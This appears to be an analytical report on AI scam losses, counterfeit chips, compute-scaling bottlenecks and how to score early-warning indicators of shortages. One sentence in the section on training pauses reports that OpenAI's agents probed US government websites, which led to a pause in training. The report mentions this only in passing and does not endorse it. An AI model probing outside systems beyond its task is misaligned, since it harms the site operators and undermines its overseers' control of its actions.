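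The label can also include too much, since a complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" would qualify even if the scammer used no AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, which is plausible but assumes that scams wrongly counted as AI are rarer than AI scams that victims don't recognize. The FBI treats the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion of investment fraud as proof that many victims don't recognize AI, but the gap alone can't prove this because some of those scams may not have involved AI.

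The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. Its rows add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves 40% of the AI-related complaints without a type.

The FBI first tracked AI-related complaints in 2025, so there is no trend yet. The next figure will be hard to interpret because it depends on how many victims mention AI as well as how often scammers use it. Suppose scammers use AI against 100,000 of the people who complain each year. If 20% of them mention AI in the first year and 40% in the second, the count doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 even though scammers used AI no more than before.

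Total fraud losses are a poor substitute for the missing trend in AI-related losses. They grew 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before chatbots were widely available, and have grown 21–33% a year since then. They are also 23 times as large as the losses labeled AI-related, so anyone checking an old projection against the FBI's figures needs to know whether it covered total or AI-related losses.

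### The $6.3 billion estimate

Most victims never complain. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), updated in July, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. It starts from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement:

estimated losses = reported losses × (1 ÷ 0.14) ≈ $893 million × 7.1 ≈ $6.3 billion

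The advocacy group calls this conservative, because some studies find that only 4–5% of victims report. Those rates would imply a multiplier of 20–25 and AI-related losses of $18–22 billion.

But the survey measures the share of victims who report, not the share of losses reported. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to report. If the 14 of 100 victims who report lose $10,000 each and the other 86 lose $2,000 each, total losses are $312,000, or 2.2 times the reported $140,000. Multiplying the reported losses by 7.1 would give almost $1 million.

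The multiplier also doesn't correct for victims who complain without recognizing AI. Because the Consumer Federation uses the same multiplier every year, its estimates grow exactly as fast as the reported losses and add no information about the trend. The national total already includes losses from AI-enabled fraud, since the FBI applies its AI label to complaints it has counted under other headings. The Federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is therefore wrong to describe this fraud as adding "another $6.3 billion" to the total.

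### Could scam losses slow AI growth?

Scam losses could limit compute only indirectly. Public anger over them would first have to lead to identity checks, liability or other rules. Those rules would then have to slow the deployment of AI services enough to reduce spending on data centers.

There is good evidence of political pressure. The Consumer Federation of America has sued Meta in Washington, D.C., over scam advertisements. Santa Clara County in California and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands have filed separate suits against Meta over such advertisements. In July 2026 the federation testified before the Senate's Committee on Aging at a hearing titled "The AI Deception Machine".

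The proposed rules mostly concern social media. The SCAM Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make platforms verify advertisers and act against fraudulent content. Proposals in New York would hold social media platforms accountable for fraud. This focus makes sense, because the Federal Trade Commission found that people lost far more to scams on Facebook than to scams by text or email. But verifying advertisers doesn't restrict who can use a chatbot or how many chips a lab can run.

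Rules aimed at AI developers might still have little effect on compute. If a law required voice-cloning services to verify that speakers had consented, those services might lose customers, but a company short of servers could use the freed capacity for something else. Weaker demand would slow the growth of working capacity only if demand fell below what the scarcest input could support, and developers have had too little compute to meet demand.

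Meta is a possible exception, because it is both a target of the lawsuits and a large builder of data centers. Heavy damages or a loss of advertising revenue could reduce its AI budget. This may be the most direct way for fraud to affect compute, but it depends on all scam advertising, whether or not the scammers use AI.

Neither the FBI's account of AI scams nor the Consumer Federation's report connects fraud losses to the supply of compute. Even if each step between the two is plausible, there are too many steps for losses to predict supply well. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that scams lead to a new federal law, a 20% chance that such a law applies to AI developers, and a 20% chance that it then reduces data center spending, the chance of all three is 2% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2).

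### Counterfeits during the chip shortage

Fraud against buyers of parts is more closely connected to supply. *An analysis of 2021 reported parts* (Mark Snider, 2022) describes how shortages and long lead times push buyers toward unfamiliar online sellers, where they risk receiving counterfeits or paying for parts that never arrive. Snider is president of ERAI, a US company that collects reports of suspect parts. Most of its reports concern counterfeits, and the rest concern parts with other defects.

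The table combines figures from Lee (2022) and ERAI's annual reports. Wire fraud here means a buyer transferred money for parts that never arrived.

| Year | Suspect parts | Wire fraud cases | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 963 | – | end of a capacitor shortage |
| 2020 | 463 | 70 | pandemic shutdowns |
| 2021 | 504 | 101 | severe chip shortage |
| 2022 | 768 | – | supply chains reopen, chip sales flat |
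| 2023 | 786 | – | chip sales fall |
| 2024 | 1,055 | – | chip sales rise 12% |
| 2025 | 748 | – | chip sales rise 26% |

Someone tracking counterfeits would have missed the 2021 shortage. ERAI recorded only about half as many suspect parts that year as in 2019. Snider suggested that shutdowns in China had made it harder for counterfeiters to operate, and that better fakes were escaping detection. The count rose by about half in 2022. In *2022 Annual Report*, ERAI's Akhoundov attributed the increase to the reopening of supply chains.

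Wire fraud followed the shortage more closely. Cases rose 44% in 2021 to a record, and there had been only 17 five years earlier. They are also easier to detect, because a buyer can notice a missing delivery without laboratory tests. But Snider presented the 2021 figure in late June 2022. Chip sales were flat that year and fell the next, so anyone who took the record as a sign of worsening scarcity would have been acting near the end of the boom.

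Small changes in reporting can also greatly change the counterfeit totals. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* attributes 248 of that year's parts to a single batch of fake fan assemblies reported by the US government. Without it, the count would have been 807, barely above 2023. The reports also don't always agree. The 2022 edition gives a 35% increase over 2021, which implies about 569 parts in 2021 instead of 504. ERAI may have added late reports after publishing the lower figure.

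ERAI's counts have followed chip sales in only one of the last four years, although Akhoundov writes in *2025 Annual Report* that they have historically done so. They rose in 2022 while sales were flat, rose slightly in 2023 while sales fell, and fell in 2025 while sales grew by a quarter. Akhoundov explains the 2025 fall by saying that high-end AI parts, which drove about 35% of the sales growth, are harder to counterfeit. If he is right, ERAI's data will be least informative about the parts that matter most for AI.

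A low count can also reflect weak testing. Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test, so a buyer who ran no other test would have accepted them. When reports fell to 771 in 2017, ERAI's explanations ranged from better purchasing practices to poor enforcement of reporting rules, according to Jorgensen (2018).

### Before, with or after prices?

Counterfeiting becomes more profitable when prices rise. If a fake memory module costs $10 to make and sells for half the genuine price, the counterfeiter earns $20 when the genuine module sells for $60 and $110 when it sells for $240. Counterfeiters need time to make and sell the fakes, and buyers need time to discover them. Counterfeits should usually follow price rises, unless a shortage drives buyers to unfamiliar sellers before prices reflect it.

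The capacitor shortage of 2018–19 fits this pattern. Capacitors, small components that store electric charge, had historically made up just under 3% of ERAI's reports, according to CALCE's *Richard Smith Provides a "Review of Reported Counterfeit Data*. In May 2018, Electronic Design's *ECIA Warns Industry to Look Out for Counterfeit Parts* reported that an industry association was already tracking the shortage. ERAI's capacitor reports spiked in 2019, to 165, or 17% of all suspect parts. By then the market had turned, with sales of passive components, which include capacitors, falling 13.7% in 2019 after surging in 2018, according to SemiMedia's *ECIA*. These figures measure sales rather than prices, but the order of events suggests that counterfeits lagged the shortage.

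The capacitor reports at least identified the scarce part. Murata, a capacitor maker, became the most counterfeited brand in 2019, and ERAI linked this to the shortage. By 2024 the number of suspect capacitors had fallen to six.

The current memory shortage looks similar so far. DRAM contract prices were already rising sharply by the end of 2025, but Akhoundov reports that suspect memory chips declined slightly over the full year. The best-known reports of fakes came later. On 10 May 2026 a Japanese user posted photos of fake DDR5 laptop modules with pieces of plastic in place of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers are selling fake DDR5 with empty plastic chips* (2026). DDR5 is the latest generation of DRAM for computers. Wccftech's *Fake DDR5 Memory Sticks Flood The PC Markets* found 16 GB fakes listed for 12,845 yen (about $85) as junk not confirmed to work, with no returns.

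Counting such articles would exaggerate the problem, because some report the same incident. PC Gamer's *We're starting to get convincing counterfeit DDR5 modules* (2026) covers the same Japanese post, along with a sale of nine fake SK Hynix modules. Fake memory is not new, and high prices may have made journalists more interested in it.

The companies whose products are being copied provide somewhat stronger evidence. At the 2026 Computex trade fair, representatives told Tom's Hardware that counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color modules had spread across Chinese marketplaces (*Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales*, 2026). V-Color's sales to certain clients had fallen. The fakes used circuit boards identical to those in the originals, which suggests organized production.

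All of this concerns memory for personal computers. Large data center companies usually buy from manufacturers under long contracts, so they are much less exposed to fakes. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80% of ERAI's reports in 2025. The server maker Supermicro was among the brands reported for the first time that year, so some reports may involve data center equipment, but ERAI doesn't specify which Supermicro parts were involved.

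### What data would make fraud a useful predictor?

AI scam losses are useful for measuring harm and judging how much pressure legislators face. They would be a better guide to regulation if the FBI published monthly figures and separated complaints with evidence of AI use, such as a cloned voice, from those that only mention AI. A repeated survey could estimate how many victims don't report and how much money they lose. To connect the losses to compute, a forecaster would also need a record of each resulting restriction, including the AI services it covered and how their use changed. For now, the text of bills is more informative than losses because it shows whether a rule would apply to AI developers or only to advertisers.

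Counterfeit reports can confirm which ordinary component is scarce and that the shortage has reached small buyers. ERAI already records whether a part was readily available when someone reported it, which could make the reports more useful. In 2023, parts with long lead times made up 32.8% of reports and readily available parts 13.2%, according to Akhoundov's *2023 Annual Report*. In 2024, readily available parts appeared more than twice as often as those with long lead times. Akhoundov takes the 2024 figures as a sign that availability matters little. But the reversal could also mean that fewer parts were scarce that year, in which case these shares add little to the lead times themselves.

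Monthly counts for each type of part would allow a proper test if they came with the number of parts tested. A laboratory that tests twice as many parts will find more fakes even if counterfeiting hasn't increased. Undelivered orders should be counted separately, since they rose in 2021 while counterfeits stayed low. The FBI can't currently provide that count because its category for undelivered goods and unpaid sales, which recorded $503 million of losses in 2025, doesn't separate computer parts from other products.

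With such data, a forecaster could check whether fraud reports rose before prices in several shortages, and how often they rose when no shortage followed. If TrendForce is right that memory prices will start falling in early 2028, the next test will be whether the monthly number of reports of fake and undelivered memory falls first.

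## How does a shortage become slower AI scaling?

Long delivery times, grid disputes and export rules can all delay data centers, but these delays don't necessarily slow AI scaling. Suppose compute triples every year and every new project starts arriving six months late. The world reaches each level of compute six months later, but compute goes on tripling every year. Growth stays lower only if the delays keep lengthening, or if the supply of the scarce input grows more slowly than compute used to.

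### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that lead times will keep getting longer. A lab that outgrows rented chips needs its own data centers, and eventually new power plants and chip factories, which take longer to build. Investors can't be sure the compute will pay off, so they fund growth in stages and check the results of each stage before funding the next. As projects get longer, the results arrive later and compute grows more slowly.

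The essay measures lead time from the planning of an AI model to its deployment.

| What limits the lab | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
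| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time rises by about 4.5 years, or about 1.1 years per tenfold increase. This roughly matches the essay's guess of one extra year. Another passage in the essay mentions eight months, which fits the table less well.

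Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2× per year. At that rate OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2030:

log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. Adding 1.8 years once moves the date only to 2032, but the essay gives a date of around 2035 because the delays accumulate. It doesn't include a formula. One way to reproduce the date is to assume that compute grows in steps of 2.2× and that each step waits for the previous one. Each step then adds about four months (0.34 years) to the lead time, and all later steps take that much longer too.

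| Compute reached | Time for the step | Date | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 years | mid-2026 | 2.2× |
| $73 billion | 1.3 years | late 2027 | 1.8× |
| $160 billion | 1.7 years | mid-2029 | 1.6× |
| $351 billion | 2.0 years | mid-2031 | 1.5× |
| $773 billion | 2.4 years | end of 2033 | 1.4× |
| $1 trillion | 0.9 years (part of a step) | late 2034 | 1.3× |

With eight months per tenfold increase, the same calculation gives mid-2033. With four months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, it gives early 2032. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to this number, which Epoch AI estimated from six rough categories, and to the assumption that each step starts only after the previous one finishes.

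### Growth since the essay

So far, growth has sped up. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× per year and Anthropic's 4×. Under the calculation above, growth would have fallen to about 1.8× by then.

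Some of the extra spending reflects higher rental prices, so physical capacity is a better test. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives the company's power capacity for three years. Epoch AI converts that capacity into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second.

| End of year | Power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
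| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |
| 2026 (outside forecasts) | 5–6 GW | – |

Power roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity quadrupled. Capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at about 40% a year (3 × 1.4 ≈ 4). The forecasts for 2026 imply that power will roughly triple again.

OpenAI's larger claims are less useful for this test because they include capacity that is not yet in use. Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem* reports that OpenAI has passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. But the company ended 2025 with only 1.9 GW in use.

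Capital spending by the largest cloud companies hasn't slowed either. It has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Investors seem to pay in stages, as the essay predicted. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says the company commits capital in portions as demand appears, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). But investors haven't had to wait for returns from each new data center, because the existing ones bring in revenue every month. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, long before many of the sites it was financing could open.

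The essay already covers other ways to shorten the wait. Developers can start on permits before they have funding, and xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. A good year for OpenAI doesn't refute the argument, because the longest lead times in the table apply to labs with about $300 billion worth of compute, and OpenAI isn't close to that yet.

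### What can absorb a shortage?

Other companies' chips have been the largest buffer against a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world total if they took a larger share. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100 equivalents without adding to the world's supply.

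This buffer can't last. If the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of that total within five years. If the total grows only 2.5× per year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, they will reach 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4× growth would then require capex to more than double every year.

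A lab can also move its own chips from experiments to its largest training run. Suppose 10% of a lab's research compute goes to that run, and the lab wants the run to grow 5× per year while its total research compute only doubles. The run's share has to rise to 25% after one year and 62.5% after two, and it reaches 100% halfway through the third. The lab would have fewer chips for the experiments that improve its next model.

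A lab that moves chips from customers to research loses revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports OpenAI's view that more compute would have brought in more customers and revenue. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interviewee describes how companies ration computing through usage limits and smaller models. ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses which model answers each question, and Anthropic made Claude Sonnet, one of its smaller models, its default. A lab that is short of money may instead move chips from research to paying customers, so training slows first.

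More efficient algorithms let a lab get the same performance from less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that each year hardware improves 1.5×, spending on it grows 2.5×, and algorithmic efficiency improves 3×. Multiplied together, these raise "effective compute" by about 11× a year. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5× a year.

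That figure probably overstates the protection, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. In the paper's model, AI's help with research could keep progress accelerating without more compute or researchers only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it has been rising.

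Finally, developers can spread one training run over several sites. If no single site can get more than 1 GW, five linked sites might still support a 5 GW run. This helps with local grid shortages but not with a shortage of memory, since the run needs just as many chips as it would at one site. The connections between sites also have to be fast enough that the chips don't spend too much time waiting for data.

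### From less compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. The research organization METR found that the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

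In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and further improvements may become harder to find. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Since time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, the model implies:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

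Here c is a constant, and growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving a growth rate of 4× per year gives 2× per year. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so c is about 1. If compute growth halves, time horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven.

A slowdown delays distant milestones most. Reaching a horizon eight times as long takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Reaching one 64 times as long takes six doublings, so the delay grows from 21 months to 42.

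Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections through 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implies.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms are almost the same within each family, so differences in time horizon should come mostly from compute. Ten times as much training compute lengthened the horizon by about 2.8×, with similar results in both families. But the gains seemed to level off for the largest systems. If returns do diminish, a 50% horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

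The model's weakest assumption is that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes its prediction little, and halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. AI researchers could change the prediction much more. Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October. If that continues, a compute shortage would delay capabilities less than the model predicts, at least until researchers run short of compute for experiments.

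### Which input will stop scaling first?

Forecasts differ partly because some ask what is physically possible and others ask what companies will pay for.

| Forecast | Most likely limit | When |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | power, chips, data or latency | after 2030 on current trends |
| Epoch AI, 2025 (lead times) | investors waiting for results | soon |
| Epoch AI, 2025 (*AI in 2030*) | investment, regulation, chips or energy | probably after 2030 |
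| Safety Report, February 2026 | investment | uncertain |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | growth of total capex | within a few years |
| The Information | capital | already emerging |

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that a conservative supply of each input would allow. It assumed that runs last two to nine months and that one company can gather 10–40% of the available chips or distributed power. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The analysis mostly left out whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed, so it doesn't contradict the lead-time essay.

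In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for each physical input:

- **Power:** The largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 GW on current trends. Efforts to expand the US power supply and link data centers should support runs of around 10 GW.
- **Chips:** Production could allow training runs 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, while the current trend requires an increase of 10,000 times.
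- **Data:** Developers are close to using all the high-quality text on the public internet, but they can also train on images, video and text that AI models generate.

The margins for power and chips are smaller than they look. A run at the top of the power range would need 60% more than the 10 GW that Bengio and colleagues expect to be available. The margin for chips depends on the growth rate. Seven years of growth at 4× per year gives about a 16,000-fold increase, but 5× per year gives about 78,000-fold, which is close to the limit. Bengio and colleagues also use the 10–40% range, so their forecast isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's.

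Latency, the delay as data moves between chips, gets less attention in recent forecasts, but Genewein and colleagues still consider it a serious engineering problem. As models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than computing, so adding more chips gives diminishing returns.

Epoch AI has since changed its view of the likely limits more than its overall outlook. Its *AI in 2030* still forecasts exponential growth through 2030, but lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible threats. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another analysis, in which Epoch AI expected companies to get enough chips and capital but perhaps not enough power.

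These forecasts also miss shortages that begin and end before 2030. The memory shortage is limiting chip output now, even though memory makers could expand enough by 2030 to support the trend. Anyone forecasting the next two years should therefore give more weight to current evidence on memory, 3 nm logic and grid connections than to estimates of what will be possible in 2030.

### Could financing be the limit?

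The financing of Anthropic's data centers suggests that lenders are still willing to fund AI infrastructure. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centers.

Anthropic's suppliers carry much of the risk that it stops paying for its computing. A separate company borrows the money, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google provides similar support for the data centers. Financing could therefore tighten even while demand for AI kept growing, if lenders lost confidence in Broadcom or Google or if suppliers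 became less willing to guarantee customers' debts.

The gap between interest rates on debt with and without a guarantee helps measure that risk. Investors accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but demanded 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $10 billion of debt, a borrower would pay $275 million more a year at the higher rate. The guarantee explains only part of the gap, because the cheaper debt also gets repaid first. A wider gap in later deals with the same structure would suggest that lenders were more worried about AI labs. A rise in both rates together could just reflect higher interest rates across the economy.

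The biggest cloud companies have mostly funded their capital expenditure (capex) with their own cash, but that is changing. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use their reserves to keep increasing capex.

AI capex will probably stop growing at its recent rate before 2030, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it then grew 70% a year, it would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world output.

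A break in the trend would be much less severe than a collapse in funding. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centers could reach 156 GW by 2030, at a cost of almost $7 trillion. If capex were $1 trillion in 2026 and then grew 15% a year, it would total $6.7 trillion by the end of 2030. Companies could therefore pay for most of the projected expansion even if capex grew far more slowly than it does now.

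The risk of a sudden fall in spending is harder to estimate. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, which critics call circular financing. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* argues that a pullback by Nvidia could force its customers to cut or delay capex. The post also discusses whether Jensen Huang's departure would undermine these deals, but he returned after 11 days. The risk is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that spending has fallen.

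### Did a shortage cause the slowdown?

AI scaling may slow after a shortage warning for reasons unrelated to the shortage. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks because of safety concerns. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

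These pauses reduced training without reducing the number of chips. A forecaster who measured only the largest training run could have blamed the slowdown on a real but unrelated memory shortage. The effect on new models may have been brief, since Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdowns among the possible obstacles to AI progress, and say accidents, misuse and public backlash could cause them. They expect competition between companies and countries to work against such slowdowns.

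Companies may also choose smaller training runs because larger ones aren't profitable. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as expected from its extra compute. A shortage would probably affect chips and prices differently than a choice to train smaller models, which helps tell the two apart.

| Cause | New compute coming online | GPU rental prices | Distinguishing evidence |
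|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or memory shortage | slows | rise | data centers with power wait for chips |
| Power shortage | slows | rise | chips wait in storage |
| Tighter financing | slows later | rise or fall | borrowing costs rise and developers cancel orders |
| Weak demand | slows later | fall | working GPUs stand idle |
| Training pause | continues | steady or fall | the company stops runs it has the chips for |
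| Smaller runs by choice | continues | little change | models improve with less training compute |

A delay can have several causes at once. Suppose a lab planned to use 100,000 GPUs for a training run, received only 80,000 because of a shortage, and then paused the run for a month for an unrelated reason. Both events can delay the model, but only the missing 20,000 GPUs are evidence of a bottleneck. If those GPUs would have arrived during the pause, the shortage may not have delayed the model.

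Gaps between large projects can also look like a slowdown. Epoch AI expects no data center to have much more computing capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The record for a single site, which has doubled every seven months, would then barely move for several quarters. Epoch AI expects it to return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when several larger sites open. Total compute can meanwhile keep growing at smaller sites, so a flat record would be a false alarm unless worldwide chip sales or installed capacity also slowed.

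## How well have such signals predicted shortages?

Some warnings of shortages are now old enough to check. To judge an indicator fairly, a forecaster has to count all four possible results: a warning followed by a shortage, a warning with no shortage, a shortage with no warning, and neither a warning nor a shortage. The famous failures alone are not enough, because even a good indicator raises some false alarms and a bad one is sometimes right by luck.

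### Scoring a warning

Economists developed a standard way to test such signals for currency crises, in which a currency suddenly loses value or a country loses much of its foreign reserves. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) tracked indicators such as exports and counted each crossing of a threshold as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months.

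The method also works for shortages, once the forecaster has chosen an outcome, a threshold and a time window. Suppose the outcome is a transformer shortage that delays data centers, the threshold is an average wait of 100 weeks, and the window is 12 months. The results over 100 months might be:

| | Shortage within 12 months | No shortage within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wait above 100 weeks | 12 hits | 16 false alarms |
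| Wait below 100 weeks | 8 misses | 64 correct silences |

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the false-alarm rate by the hit rate:

(16 ÷ 80) ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 20% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.33

The false-alarm rate here is the share of calm months in which the indicator signaled, so lower is better. It is easy to confuse with the share of signals that were false, which is much higher in this example, at 57% (16 of 28).

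The ratio also determines how much a signal should change a forecast:

odds after a signal = odds before ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

A shortage followed 20 of the 100 months, so the odds before a signal are 20 to 80, or 0.25. After a signal they rise to 0.75, which is a 43% chance. If the indicator had also signaled in 60% of the calm months, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 20%. An indicator that signals every month also has a ratio of 1, even though it signals before every shortage.

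*Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) reports noise-to-signal ratios from 0.22 to 1.32 for 15 monthly indicators of currency crises. The inflation-adjusted exchange rate was the best indicator, and a crisis followed 62% of its signals. An indicator based on interest rates had a ratio of 1.00. It correctly called 86% of the crises, but a crisis followed only 26% of its signals, about the same as the chance of a crisis following any given month, so it gave almost three false signals for every correct one. The paper describes a ratio of 1 as meaning just as many false alarms as good signals, which is true of the rates but not of the counts.

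### Why a low ratio isn't enough

An indicator can also look good because researchers chose its threshold to fit past crises. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well three models designed before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, which used the method of Kaminsky and colleagues, estimated each country's chance of a crisis within 24 months. Berg and Pattillo tested two probability thresholds for raising an alarm.

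| Alarm when the estimated chance exceeds | Pre-crisis months caught | Calm months with an alarm | Share of alarms that were false | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 of 122 | 52 of 338 | 63% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 5 of 122 | 1 of 338 | 17% | 0.07 |

The higher threshold has a far better ratio but misses 96% of the pre-crisis months, so reports should always give the hit rate alongside the ratio. The better threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

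Even the lower threshold beat guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000) found that a similar model frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never happened. She still considered it useful for deciding which countries to examine more closely.

### Chip lead times in 2021–22

The chip shortage of 2021–22 is the best-documented test of lead times as a signal. Susquehanna Financial Group tracks the average wait for all kinds of chips, and many of the chips in short supply were for cars. The waits in the table come from TechSpot, fDi Intelligence, two 2021 Bloomberg articles (*Chip Lead Times Stretch to 16 Weeks Indicating More Supply Angst* and *Chip Crisis in ‘Danger Zone’ as Wait Times Reach New Record*), SemiMedia's *Bloomberg* (2022) and Transport Topics' *Chip Delivery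 Times Shrink in Sign That Supply Crunch Is Easing*. The estimates of lost production come from S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023).

| Month | Average wait | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 12.7 weeks | before the pandemic |
| May 2020 | 13.6 weeks | early in the pandemic |
| March 2021 | 16 weeks | already above the 2018 peak |
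| April 2021 | 17 weeks | shortages had already hit carmakers |
| December 2021 | 25.8 weeks | over 9.5 million vehicles lost during the year |
| May 2022 | 27.1 weeks | 3 million vehicles lost during the year |
| September 2022 | 26.3 weeks | many chipmakers worried about having too many chips |

Lead times clearly showed the shortage but gave little warning of its start. They had grown by less than a week by May 2020, and carmakers were already short of chips when Susquehanna called lead times the "danger zone" a year later. The rise in early 2021 gave a few months' warning that the shortage would get worse. It was worst in the third quarter, when carmakers lost production of 3.5 million vehicles.

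Lead times were a poor guide to the end of the shortage. They peaked in May 2022, at least seven months after the worst quarter for carmakers. In September they were still twice their pre-pandemic level, even though demand for personal computers had slumped and AMD's quarterly sales had missed projections by more than $1 billion.

The average wait also didn't show which input would run short next. In August 2021, IHS Markit forecast global production of 80.8 million light vehicles that year. A month later it cut the forecast to 75.8 million, largely because a lockdown in Malaysia had disrupted chip packaging and testing, according to Reuters' *Chip supply testing woes to further curb light vehicle production in 2021* (2021). The average wait across all chips could reflect this disruption only after it had delayed deliveries.

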